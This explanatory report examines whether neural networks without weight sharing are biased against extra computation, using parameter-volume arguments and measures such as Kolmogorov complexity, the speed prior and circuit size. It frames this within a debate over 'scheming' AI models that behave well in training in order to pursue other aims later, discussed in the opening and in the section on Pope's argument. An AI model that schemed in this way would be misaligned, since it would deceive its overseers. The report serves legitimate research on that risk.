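# Do neural networks pay for extra computation in parameters? Inductive biases with and without weight sharing

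## Parameters, weight sharing and inductive bias

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the function fits some data. Some researchers infer that a network which never uses the same weight twice will favour solutions that compute little, because each extra step needs extra weights, whereas a network that reuses its weights can repeat a step without needing more. This report examines whether that inference holds, and for which networks. The answer matters for explaining why trained networks generalise at all. People have also used the inference in a dispute about AI models that might scheme, meaning that they behave well in training so as to pursue other aims later.

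### What a network stores and what it does

A network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. To get each output, a layer adds a constant to a weighted sum of the inputs, then applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. For a fully connected (or dense) layer, *Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the sum as $Wz + b$, where $z$ is the list of inputs, $W$ is a table with one weight for each pair of input and output, and $b$ is the list of constants. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to answer, during which the parameters stay fixed.

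A multilayer perceptron consists only of dense layers and nonlinearities, and it shares no weights. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville point out in their textbook chapter *Convolutional Networks* that each entry of the weight matrix multiplies one input, once per forward pass. A network like this, in which every connection has its own parameter, is an unshared network.

Weight sharing means using the same parameter at several places or steps of the computation. Convolutional networks share weights across positions by applying the same small grid of weights, called a filter, around every pixel of an image. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) writes a one-dimensional convolutional layer as $z_i = \sum_j w_{i-j}\,x_j$, where each weight depends only on the relative position of input and output. If $w_{i-j}$ is replaced by $w_{ij}$, every pair of positions has its own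 weight. Setting these weights to zero beyond a certain distance gives a locally connected network, which has the same connections as the convolutional one but doesn't share weights. Locally connected networks are rare in practice, but comparing them with convolutional networks isolates the effect of sharing. A comparison with a dense layer doesn't, because a dense layer also connects each output to every input.

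Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in the Machine*, distinguish between sharing weights to reduce the number of free parameters and sharing them to guarantee that the network applies exactly the same operation everywhere in the input. They separately discuss sharing over time, which occurs when a recurrent network unfolds along a sequence.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary, the hidden state $h$. The essay *Recurrence Is Weight Sharing Across Time, and It Costs You* gives the step as

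$$h_t = \tanh(W_{xh}\,x_t + W_{hh}\,h_{t-1} + b).$$

The weights have no subscript $t$, so the same small computation runs at every step, whatever the sequence's length. Recurrent networks are the classic example of a looped network, one that applies the same block of layers repeatedly. More recent looped networks don't need a new input at each step and instead feed the block's output back into it. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two depths, the number of distinct layers in the block, $L$, and the number of layers executed when the block runs $R$ times, $RL$.

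The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, shares weights across positions in a text but not across layers. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer applies the same weights to every token. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Dynamic Parameter Reuse Augments Reasoning via Latent Chain of Thought*, a standard transformer uses each parameter once per token, except for a table of word representations that some models use for both input and output. On a text of 1,000 tokens, a weight in a given layer is therefore used 1,000 times, always at the same depth. A model that writes a chain of thought, intermediate text that it reads back, uses all its weights again for each token it writes.

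Weights can also be partly shared. In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) loop a block of layers but give each loop its own small correction to the shared weights. For a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix applied in eight loops, strict sharing stores one million numbers, while eight separate matrices store eight million. Adding a rank-8 correction for each loop (the product of a 1,000-by-8 and an 8-by-1,000 matrix) brings the total to 1,128,000, so the loops can differ a little with 12.8% more parameters than strict sharing.

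### Nine weights or nine thousand

For example, a layer might apply a filter of 3 by 3 weights to a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels. The filter produces one output per pixel, and a border of zeros around the image (zero padding) gives the edge pixels the neighbours they lack. We ignore the additive constants. The layer does nine multiplications at each of the 1,024 positions, or 9,216 in all.

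A convolutional layer stores 9 weights for this task, while a locally connected layer, which has a separate filter at each of the 1,024 positions, stores 9,216. Both do 9,216 multiplications, and they compute the same function if every local filter equals the convolutional one. A dense layer from 1,024 inputs to 1,024 outputs stores 1,048,576 weights and does one multiplication per weight. It can also compute this function if the weights linking distant pixels are zero and the rest match the convolutional filter.

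Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point with a filter that finds vertical edges in a photograph by subtracting from each pixel its neighbour on the left. A convolution does this with two weights and 267,960 arithmetic operations. A matrix for the same transformation needs 178,640 nonzero entries, but it takes the same number of operations if the computer skips the zeros. Weight sharing therefore reduces storage without changing the running time of the forward pass.

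The gap widens when the network filters its own output again. Suppose it does so for ten rounds, with a nonlinearity after each:

| Ten rounds on a 32×32 image | Weights | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| One filter, the same in every round (looped) | 9 | 92,160 |
| A new filter for each round (ordinary convolutional network) | 90 | 92,160 |
| A new filter for each position and each round (locally connected) | 92,160 | 92,160 |
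| Dense layers | 10,485,760 | 10,485,760 |

Parameters and computation are separate quantities, and the architecture determines the ratio between them. In an ordinary transformer the two grow together with depth, as Ekbote and colleagues note, because each new layer adds both computation and weights. If a block has $P$ parameters and one run takes $C$ computation, looping it $L$ times takes about $LC$ computation but still requires storing only $P$ parameters. Every model in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) executes twenty layers. Four layers run once, and the remaining sixteen come from a block of eight, four or two layers that runs two, four or eight times respectively. These models have about 61, 41 and 31 per cent of the parameters of a transformer of the same width with twenty separate layers.

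### From parameters to functions

Many functions can fit the same training data equally well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of them to the others. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) describes such biases as assumptions about the task that reside in the architecture and in the training algorithm, and it helps to distinguish the two.

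An architecture can make some functions impossible to express. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) explains that dense networks can express everything that the corresponding locally connected networks can, and these can express everything that the convolutional ones can. *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (2019) rewrites a convolutional network as a dense one that computes the identical function, with weight matrices full of zeros and repeated entries. Not every dense network can be rewritten as a convolutional one. Goodfellow and colleagues give portraits as an example where one may not want sharing, because a single shared filter cannot detect eyebrows at the top and a chin at the bottom.

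The inference about computation concerns how strongly a network favours some functions over others, among those it can express with or without sharing. This is a harder question than which functions sharing excludes, and answering it requires the map from parameters to functions. Each setting of the weights makes the network compute some function, and very many settings can compute the same one. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) based its explanation of why networks generalise on this map.

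When the parameters are drawn at random, the map yields a prior over functions, where $P(f)$ is the probability that the parameters compute the function $f$. Even a network small enough to solve by hand shows that this prior can favor some functions over others. Suppose the network has one input $x$, which is 0 or 1, one weight $w$ and one constant $b$, and outputs "yes" when $wx + b$ is above zero and "no" otherwise. It can compute only four functions. If $w$ and $b$ are drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero, "always yes" and "always no" each have probability 3/8, while "copy the input" and "reverse the input" each have probability 1/8. The constant functions are more likely because they occupy more of the parameter space, even though nobody built in a preference for them.

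The shape of the prior depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) proposes that each architecture, together with a distribution for drawing its weights, has a preferred level of complexity, which one can observe in untrained networks. According to *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), $P(f)$ should inform the bias of a trained network as long as training approximates Bayesian inference with $P(f)$ as the prior, meaning that it reaches each function that fits the data about as often as randomly drawing weights would. On this account, the details of the training algorithm matter little because, as *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) explains, most parameter settings that do well on the training data would also do well on new data, however they were found.

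In practice one comes upon them by gradient descent. Training starts from random weights $\theta$, measures the error $\ell$ on some examples, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A shared weight receives the sum of the corrections from all the places where the network uses it. In the example above, each of the nine weights in the convolutional filter gathers evidence from the whole image at every step, while each of the 9,216 separate weights sees one pixel.

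Most training also includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update. A simple form multiplies $\theta$ by a factor just below one before making the step above. This pushes down the weight norm, a measure of the total size of the parameters, for instance the sum of their squares. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, traces the formal treatment to Krogh and Hertz in 1991, who added to the error a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights. The penalty can be read as a Bayesian prior belief that the weights follow a bell curve around zero, though Musat notes that the form of decay now common in large networks does not fit this interpretation.

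The norm includes each stored weight once, however often the forward pass uses it. If all nine weights of the filter equal 1, the sum of squares is 9 with sharing and 9,216 without, although both networks compute the same function with the same multiplications. Training that favors a small norm could therefore discourage extra computation in an architecture without weight sharing but not in one that reuses its weights.

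### Operations performed and operations specified

The claim that a network needs more parameters for every operation it performs is easily confused with the claim that it needs more only for every different operation its parameters must specify. In both claims, the parameter requirement of a computation is the number of bits to which the parameters must be fixed for the network to carry it out. Running time and the number of weights in memory can't serve as the measure, because they don't depend on which function a given layer computes. A dense layer with 1,048,576 weights stores all of them and carries out 1,048,576 multiplications whatever their values, even if they are all zero. Functions differ in how many of the weights must take particular values, and how exactly.

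Nine numbers and the instruction "do this everywhere" are enough to describe a dense layer that computes the 3×3 filter, but the layer's parameters cannot encode that instruction. Excluding multiplications by padding, 8,836 of its weights must each take one of the nine values, and the other 1,039,740 must be zero or close to it. An unshared network therefore needs separate weights for each operation it performs, even when it performs the same operation elsewhere. A convolutional layer stores the nine numbers once and reuses them at every position, so its parameters only need to specify the filter.

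The two claims lead to different expectations about a learner that favors solutions with few parameters. If every operation performed needs its own parameters, the learner will avoid long computations. If only different operations do, it will avoid long *descriptions*, and a long computation that repeats one simple step may be among the things it can learn with the fewest parameters. For example, a network can determine whether a string of 1,000 binary digits contains an odd number of ones by keeping one bit in memory and flipping it at every 1. A recurrent network needs weights for a single flip, while an unshared network that follows the same procedure needs 1,000 copies of them. The unshared network could follow some other procedure, and counting weights can't settle which one it would learn. Theorists have a measure for each case. Circuit size is the number of elementary operations in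 a fixed, loop-free network that computes a function, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it, however long the program runs.

Most architectures in use fall under both claims, depending on where an operation is repeated. An ordinary convolutional network can repeat an operation at another position without extra parameters, but needs another set of weights to repeat it in a later layer. Similarly, a standard transformer that applies the same operation at 500 token positions in one layer needs only one set of weights for it. To apply the operation three times in sequence within a single forward pass, the transformer needs three layers, each with its own weights for the operation.

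## The argument that each computation must be paid for in parameters

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that a neural network needs extra parameters for everything it computes, so training will tend to leave out computation that the network doesn't need. Pope was replying to Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), which asks whether training could produce models that scheme. One of Carlsmith's reasons for taking this possibility seriously is a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of such arguments, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get Xs unless we have a strong reason to expect Ys. In Carlsmith's version, many goals could give a model a motive to scheme, while far fewer would lead it to do well in training for other reasons. Pope objected that counting goals gives the wrong answer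 and that one should count parameter settings instead.

### The llama that nobody sees

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a lighthouse. It could draw the lighthouse directly, or it could draw a llama in its early layers, delete it, and draw the lighthouse in its later layers. The finished picture would be the same. There are many possible llamas but only one way to draw none, so if we judged which process was more likely by counting the possibilities, we would conclude that most image generators draw a llama and then delete it.

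Pope argues that this count is wrong because it ignores the weights. If the early layers don't have to compute anything, their weights can take almost any values. But if they draw llamas, their weights must form a working llama-drawing circuit, and other weights must remove the llama before it spoils the picture. Pope claims that these requirements rule out far more weight settings than the variety of llamas adds.

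A rough calculation supports Pope here. Suppose that drawing and deleting one particular llama takes 1,000 parameters, each of which must fall in a range that a random draw hits with probability 1/256 (8 bits). Random weights would then produce that llama with probability $2^{-8000}$. Suppose also that 100 of these parameters determine which llama appears, while the other 900 do the drawing and deleting. If any llama will do, the 100 parameters can take any value, but the other 900 are still constrained, so the probability rises to at most $2^{-7200}$. However many llamas are possible, accepting any of them removes only the bits needed to choose one.

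### Four premises and a sum

Pope didn't number the steps of the argument, but it needs four premises:

1. Training favours functions that occupy much of parameter space.
2. A network carries out a computation only if some of its parameters take values that make it happen.
3. Each parameter that must take a particular value shrinks the available volume by some factor, so the costs of several computations add up in bits.
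4. In a network without weight sharing, every step needs parameters of its own.

It follows that training penalises extra computation in such a network, including steps that merely repeat earlier ones.

The size of the penalty follows from a short sum. Let a computation have $k$ steps, each of which needs $m$ parameters, and let a random draw put any one of these parameters in the right range with probability $2^{-b}$. If the draws are independent, the computation occupies a share of parameter space equal to

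$$\left(2^{-b}\right)^{km} = 2^{-kmb},$$

so it costs $kmb$ bits. With 100 parameters per step and 8 bits per parameter, each step costs 800 bits. A solution in two steps costs 1,600 bits and one in three steps costs 2,400, which means that the shorter solution occupies $2^{800}$ times as much of the space. Parameters that neither solution uses don't affect the comparison.

*From SLT to AIT* applies the same reasoning to computer programs of a fixed length. If the shortest program for a task takes $K$ bits and the fixed length is $N$, the remaining $N-K$ "garbage bits" can take any value without affecting the result. So at least $2^{N-K}$ of the $2^N$ programs do the task, a share of at least $2^{-K}$, and shorter programs dominate without a built-in preference for them. But a short program can run for a long time by looping, so counting programs favors short descriptions without penalizing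 long computations in general. Pope's argument needs premise 4 to get a general penalty on long computations in neural networks.

### Does training follow volume?

Researchers call premise 1 the volume hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish a strong form from weaker ones. In the strong form, training is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference with randomly drawn weights as the prior. They think this is probably false for real networks, partly because gradient descent concentrates the weights faster in directions where the error curves steeply. In a weaker form, which applies only between separate regions of low error, the chance that training ends in a region is proportional to its volume.

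The weaker form of the argument may not settle the llama example. If the llama and its deletion could be gradually reduced to nothing together without changing the finished picture, then networks with and without the llama would lie in one connected region of low error. We couldn't use a rule about which region training reaches to predict where in that region it stops.

The most direct test of premise 1 would compare trained networks with randomly drawn networks that fit the same data. Scherlis and Belrose offer less direct evidence. They found that a network deliberately trained to generalise badly had a smaller volume around it than a normally trained one.

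Carlsmith gives a different reason to expect a penalty, which doesn't rely on volume. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them for other purposes, which should improve performance. Carlsmith calls this property "parameter simplicity" and contrasts it with the length of the algorithm written as code. If parameters are scarce, training could discourage wasted computation in this way even if premise 1 is false, but the pressure would be weak in a network with many parameters to spare.

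### Is doing nothing free?

Premise 2 requires that unconstrained weights do nothing of interest, and this isn't quite true. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) constructs networks that compute the logical AND of many pairs of features. According to *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024), it also shows that randomly initialised networks are likely to emulate such constructions. If so, some simple features are available before training, and parameters are needed only to select the useful ones. This probably doesn't extend to complex features, such as one that detects llamas. One could test this by checking what untrained networks already compute, and how many weights must change before a later layer can use it.

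The llama example also requires layers with random weights to leave a finished result intact. In a twelve-layer multilayer perceptron, a result that is ready after layer four must still pass through eight more layers, whose weights must preserve it. Even a layer that computes nothing new therefore needs suitable weights, and giving it some work may constrain those weights only a little more.

Residual networks largely avoid this problem. Each block of layers adds its output to its input:

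$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1}).$$

The running sum, or residual stream, carries earlier results past a block that has no useful result to add, as long as the block doesn't add too much noise. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from trained image classifiers. In a 15-layer network without residual connections, deleting any one layer reduced performance to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, deleting a single block had no noticeable effect, except for a modest one at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Pope's argument therefore suits a residual network better than a plain multilayer perceptron, even though the perceptron is the standard example of a network that shares no weights.

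### Do the costs add up?

The costs of two computations add up exactly only if they constrain different parameters. In general, the share of parameter space in which a network carries out both A and B is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

If B can use something that A already requires, then adding B takes fewer parameters than building it alone. This objection applies to the llama example. A generator that draws llamas on request already contains a circuit for drawing them, so it might need only a few changed weights to run that circuit on every request, plus whatever parameters it needs to delete the result.

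A single weight can also take part in several computations. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons. Hänni and colleagues show that deep fully connected networks of width $d$ can emulate sparse logical circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $d = 10{,}000$, that is about a million logical operations per layer. A dense layer of width 10,000 has 100 million weights, so the network uses fewer neurons than operations but still has about a hundred weights per operation.

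Adler and Shavit proved a lower bound that gives premise 3 some of its firmest support. They consider tasks that consist of $m'$ ANDs, each taking two of $m$ inputs. A network with a fixed architecture that can perform every such task needs at least as many parameter settings as there are tasks. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, so there are roughly $499{,}500^{1000}$ lists of 1,000 different ANDs. The parameters must therefore hold about 18,900 bits, or 19 per AND. In general, the number of bits required grows at least in proportion to $m' \log m'$, even if the network may make some errors.

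The proof doesn't depend on the architecture, so it holds with or without weight sharing. The bound comes from the information needed to specify which ANDs to compute. If a task applied one AND in a thousand places according to a simple rule, there would be far fewer possible tasks, and the bound would be far smaller. The theorem therefore supports the claim that each *different* operation needs more parameters, but it doesn't show that repeating an operation does.

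Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability that randomly drawn weights would land near those of Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, and behave almost exactly like it. They got about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, which corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 for each of the model's 31 million parameters. The true number of bits is probably lower, since their method tends to underestimate such probabilities.

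Scherlis and Belrose also varied how closely the behaviour had to match. The volume shrank about as fast as it would if every parameter had its own permitted range and a hundredfold stricter tolerance made each range ten times narrower. We'd expect this if the total demand on the parameters were the sum of the demands on each one. However, measurements based on training error show slower shrinkage, and Scherlis and Belrose suspect that their own choice of measure explains the difference. These figures are also for a whole model. Premise 3 could be tested more sharply by training networks on one task, on another, and on both, then checking whether the demand on the parameters for both tasks is the sum of the demands for each.

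### Where reuse breaks the argument

One can check premise 4 by looking at a network's architecture. The premise fails when the network reuses its weights. In a looped network the same $m$ parameters serve all $k$ steps, and the computation occupies a share of $2^{-mb}$ however large $k$ is. In the example above, ten repetitions take 800 bits instead of 8,000. The network may also have to encode when to stop, but specifying a number of repetitions up to 1,000 takes only about 10 bits.

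In an ordinary transformer, premise 4 fails only in part, because it still holds for operations that follow one another within a single forward pass. Carlsmith similarly cautions that a rough estimate of the resources a model needs for extra reasoning assumes a purely feedforward network, and that it isn't clear how the estimate applies to models with more recurrent processing.

Musat proved a stronger result about looped transformers: the smallest weight norm with which they can compute a complex function depends on the function's Kolmogorov complexity, however long the computation runs. But this result concerns the smallest-norm weights that compute a function, while Pope's argument concerns what share of weight settings compute it. The equivalence between norm and complexity didn't carry over easily to randomly drawn weights. As the networks grow, independent draws produce either almost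 no networks with a small norm or almost only networks that never output anything. Showing that a looped network can repeat a computation without a larger weight norm therefore doesn't tell us which functions random weights are most likely to compute.

### Short parallel circuits and long serial ones

Pope's second argument concerns how a computation of a fixed size is arranged. Suppose a network can solve a problem with either one chain of eight steps or two independent chains of four, and both solutions constrain the same number of parameters. Pope argued that far more parameter settings implement the parallel solution, because the two short chains can shift relative to each other, while the steps of the long chain must stay in order.

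We can count the arrangements for a network of 12 layers, with each step of a chain in a later layer than the one before. The long chain occupies 8 of the 12 layers, which it can do in

$$\binom{12}{8} = 495$$

ways. Each short chain occupies 4 of the 12 layers, and there are also 495 ways of choosing those. Since the two chains are independent, together they have $495^2 = 245{,}025$ arrangements. The parallel solution therefore has 495 times as many, an advantage of about 9 bits.

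This count assumes that a residual stream carries results past the layers a chain skips, and that each layer has enough neurons to hold a step from both chains at once. If each layer could hold only one step, the two chains would have 34,650 arrangements, and the advantage would fall to about 6 bits. The choice of neurons within a layer adds many more arrangements, but about equally many to both solutions.

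| Layers in the network | Arrangements of one 8-step chain | Arrangements of two 4-step chains | Advantage of the parallel solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4,900 | 12.3 bits |
| 12 | 495 | 245,025 | 9.0 bits |
| 100 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 6.4 bits |

The parallel solution does have an advantage under these assumptions, but the advantage is only 9 bits, roughly what one parameter takes. If it needs two extra parameters to combine the results of its chains, it loses the advantage. Adding layers doesn't help, since the long chain then has more possible positions too. For longer chains, the advantage grows by roughly one to two bits per step, while each step takes 800 bits in the earlier example. Pope's "far more" is correct as a ratio, but this effect could decide only between solutions whose parameters take almost the same number of bits. Many problems also can't be split into independent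 halves.

Pope cited Veit and colleagues as evidence for a bias towards short paths. In their 110-layer network, which has 54 residual blocks, a signal can go through each block or around it, so there are $2^{54}$ paths from input to output. More than 95% of these paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. During training, however, almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, because the gradient shrinks with every block it passes through. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) likewise describe modern networks as "ensembles of shallower networks" and infer that long chains of reasoning would be hard to implement in them.

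This bias towards short paths has a different cause from the one in Pope's count. It comes from the shrinking gradient, since most paths are of medium length and counting them wouldn't favour short ones. The result is relevant to how gradient descent moves the weights, but it doesn't show that parallel solutions occupy more of parameter space.

### When extra computation saves parameters

The extra steps so far have been wasted, but computation can also replace stored information. Belrose and Pope discuss a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so a table assigning an arbitrary sum to every pair would take about 179 megabytes. The network was trained on 992 examples and generalised to other pairs, which a table of those examples couldn't do.

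The volume sum suggests that a rule should be favored over a table when the rule takes fewer bits. Each answer takes about 14.3 bits to store, so a table of all 992 takes about 14,200 bits. At 8 bits per parameter, a rule for addition takes fewer bits than the table if it constrains fewer than about 1,770 parameters. With ten times as many examples, the threshold would be about 17,700 parameters, while the rule would take the same number of bits. Adding a step that takes 800 bits reduces the total once it saves the network from storing 56 answers.

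Adler and Shavit find a similar contrast for ANDs. A network could in principle memorise the right output for every possible input. If at most $v$ of the $m$ inputs are active at once, the number of bits needed for this grows roughly as $m^v$. Their explicit construction computes the ANDs instead, and for a small fixed $v$ its parameter count grows only as $m' \log^2 m'$.

Pope's premises therefore imply that an unshared network will favour whichever solution constrains its parameters least in total, counting both the bits that carry out steps and the bits that store facts. That need not be the solution with the least computation. Pope considered whether an internal goal might save parameters by serving as a compact description of how to do well in training, and answered that the circuits for working out what the goal requires take up parameters too. Evan Hubinger, another participant in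 the scheming debate, replied that those circuits might still take fewer parameters than memorising the details. The llama example doesn't settle that disagreement, because the generator deletes the llama without using it, so drawing it saves no parameters.

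## Program length, running time and circuit size as measures of cost

Pope's premises predict that a network without weight sharing will favour the solution that constrains its parameters least, but they don't specify how much constraint a given function requires at minimum. Computer scientists have several measures of the minimum resources a computation needs, such as program length, running time and circuit size. These measures can rank two solutions differently, so it matters which one suits a given network.

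### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of a description. Take a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program. The complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has complexity close to a million bits. The measure also applies to a function with finitely many inputs, if we treat the list of its outputs, in a fixed order, as the string. Switching to another universal computer changes $K$ by at most the length of a translator between the two, so small differences in complexity mean little. No algorithm can compute $K$ for every string.

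In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a prior. If coin flips supply the bits of the program, any particular program $p$ comes up with probability $2^{-|p|}$. The probability that the output begins with $x$ is then

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where each program ends at the last bit that $U$ reads before it has printed $x$. Every extra bit halves a program's contribution, so short programs dominate the sum. Running time doesn't appear in it at all. A program that finishes in a second and one that takes a trillion years contribute equally if they have the same length.

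Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob note in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* that an equivalent definition uses programs of a single length, gives each the same probability, and then lets the length grow. Simple outputs still get higher probability than complex ones, by the "garbage bits" argument from the previous section.

### Adding a charge for time

In the 1970s Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes running time:

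$$Kt(x) = \min_p\,\{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p)\,\},$$

where $t(p)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time counts as much as adding one bit to the program. This is a mild charge, since a program that runs a trillion times longer pays only 40 bits for it.

The speed prior that Schmidhuber (2002) proposed in *The Speed Prior* rests on a schedule for running all programs in phases. In phase $i$, every program of at most $i$ bits runs for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so shorter programs get more time. Writing $p \to_i x$ when $p$ manages to print $x$ in phase $i$, the prior is

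$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

A program $p$ that needs $t$ steps first succeeds in about phase $|p| + \log_2 t$. Summing its terms from that phase onwards gives $2^{-2|p|}/t$, to within a factor of two. The probability is therefore inversely proportional to the running time, and the program's length is doubled in the exponent.

### Circuits have no loops

A circuit is a fixed network of simple operations, or gates, that passes each signal forward and never back. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The circuit size of a function is the size of its smallest circuit:

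$$C(f) = \min\{\,\text{gates in } c : c \text{ computes } f\,\}.$$

Each gate in a circuit computes once per run, so a circuit that repeats an operation needs a new gate for each repetition. In this respect, a circuit resembles a neural network without weight sharing.

A small circuit always gives a fairly short program. If each gate has two inputs, 4 bits are enough to choose among its 16 possible operations, and $\log_2(s+n)$ bits are enough to name each of its sources in a circuit with $s$ gates and $n$ inputs. The whole circuit therefore takes at most about

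$$s\,\bigl(4 + 2\log_2(s+n)\bigr)$$

bits to describe, and a program can consist of this description and a general circuit simulator. It will also run quickly.

The reverse doesn't hold, because some functions have a short program but no small circuit. A yes-or-no function of 20 binary digits has 1,048,576 possible inputs, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ such functions. By the formula above, a circuit with 20,000 gates takes about 652,000 bits to describe, so circuits of that size can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions. A short program can find one of the others by going through all the functions in order, checking each against every circuit of up to 20,000 gates, and printing the first one that none of them computes. The program might fit on a page, though its search would take too long to be practical.

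If a program finishes in a reasonable time, its running time limits how large a circuit it can require. The Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, has a head that moves along a tape and reads or writes one cell at a time, so in $T$ steps it can reach about $T$ cells. A simple way to unroll the computation is to give the circuit a copy of every cell for every step, which takes on the order of $T^2$ gates. Most of these gates do nothing useful, but the designer can't leave them out without knowing where the head will be.

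In 1979, Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer found a way to build a smaller circuit. They rewrote the machine so that the head follows the same path for all inputs of a given length. The rewritten machine takes on the order of $T \log T$ steps. Since the designer knows where the head is at each step, a fixed number of gates per step is enough, and the circuit also has on the order of $T \log T$ gates. For a million steps, this is about 20 million gates instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. The theorem gives an upper limit, and a function may have a much smaller circuit that doesn't follow the program.

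### One step, a thousand times

Suppose a solution consists of 1,000 repetitions of the 100-parameter, 800-bit step from the earlier sum. A looped network takes only about 810 bits to specify, including the stopping rule, while an unshared network with a separate copy of the step for each repetition takes 800,000 bits.

Now compare this with a rival solution that consists of ten different steps, each taking 800 bits and running once:

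| Measure, in bits | One step, run 1,000 times | Ten different steps, run once each |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | 810 | 8,000 |
| Levin's measure (length plus $\log_2$ of steps) | 820 | 8,003 |
| Schmidhuber's prior (twice the length plus $\log_2$ of steps) | 1,630 | 16,003 |
| Parameters of an unshared network | 800,000 | 8,000 |

Every measure that allows a loop, including the two that count running time, penalises the repeated step less than the ten different steps. The repeated step would have to run more than $2^{3000}$ times before Levin's measure penalised it more. In the unshared network, it needs more parameters than the ten different steps once it runs more than ten times. The penalty in Pope's argument is far harsher than the one in Levin's measure or Schmidhuber's prior because it grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its logarithm.

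However, 800,000 bits is the price of copying the step, and the unshared network may know a shortcut. If each step adds 7 to a running total, a single step that adds 7,000 does the work of all of them. Raising a number to the 1,000th power takes 999 multiplications if one multiplies by it again and again, but only 14 if one squares intermediate results. At 800 bits per multiplication, the price falls from 799,200 bits to 11,200. The relevant cost for an unshared network is that of the cheapest circuit for the function,

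$$\min_{c \text{ computes } f}\ \sum_{g \in c} b_g,$$

where $b_g$ is the number of bits needed to specify part $g$ of the circuit. This minimum is usually very hard to find. One can't infer from a long program that an unshared network will avoid the function it computes, and whether training finds the shortcuts is an empirical question.

A loop and its unrolled copies may also behave differently on new inputs. Evan Hubinger, in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), points out that an unrolled loop fails on any case that needs more repetitions than the training data did. Hubinger also imagines a learner predicting how balls bounce around in a box, where during training each ball collides only with its neighbours. The shortest program has one rule for collisions between any two balls. A program selected for speed checks only neighbouring pairs, so its predictions are wrong once the balls have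 mixed. Hubinger adds that this may matter less with varied training data, since a learner biased towards small circuits could learn the full rule from data with enough mixing.

### A measure for each architecture

In 2025 Bushnaq conjectured that the right measure depends on whether the network is recurrent. The conjecture concerns the learning coefficient, a number from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings compute the same function. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of parameters whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For small $\varepsilon$, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

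$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. In the simplest case, where $d$ parameters each have to take a particular value and the rest are free, $\lambda$ equals $d/2$. For the step with 100 parameters, $\lambda$ would be 50 in a looped network. In an unshared network with 1,000 copies of it, $\lambda$ would be 50,000 if the copies constrained all their parameters in this way.

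*Proof idea* (Bushnaq, 2025) sketches how one might prove that Bayesian learning on a recurrent network or a transformer amounts to a limited form of Solomonoff's method. The parameters act as the program, and the network runs it within fixed limits on length, time and memory. The transformer in the sketch feeds its output back into its input for a fixed number of passes, so it reuses all its weights. If the proof works, the learning coefficient in such networks should be related to something like program length. For a multilayer perceptron, which can't run its parameters as a loop, Bushnaq expects it to be related to something more like circuit complexity. Bushnaq describes the sketch as early-stage and asks readers not to take it too seriously yet.

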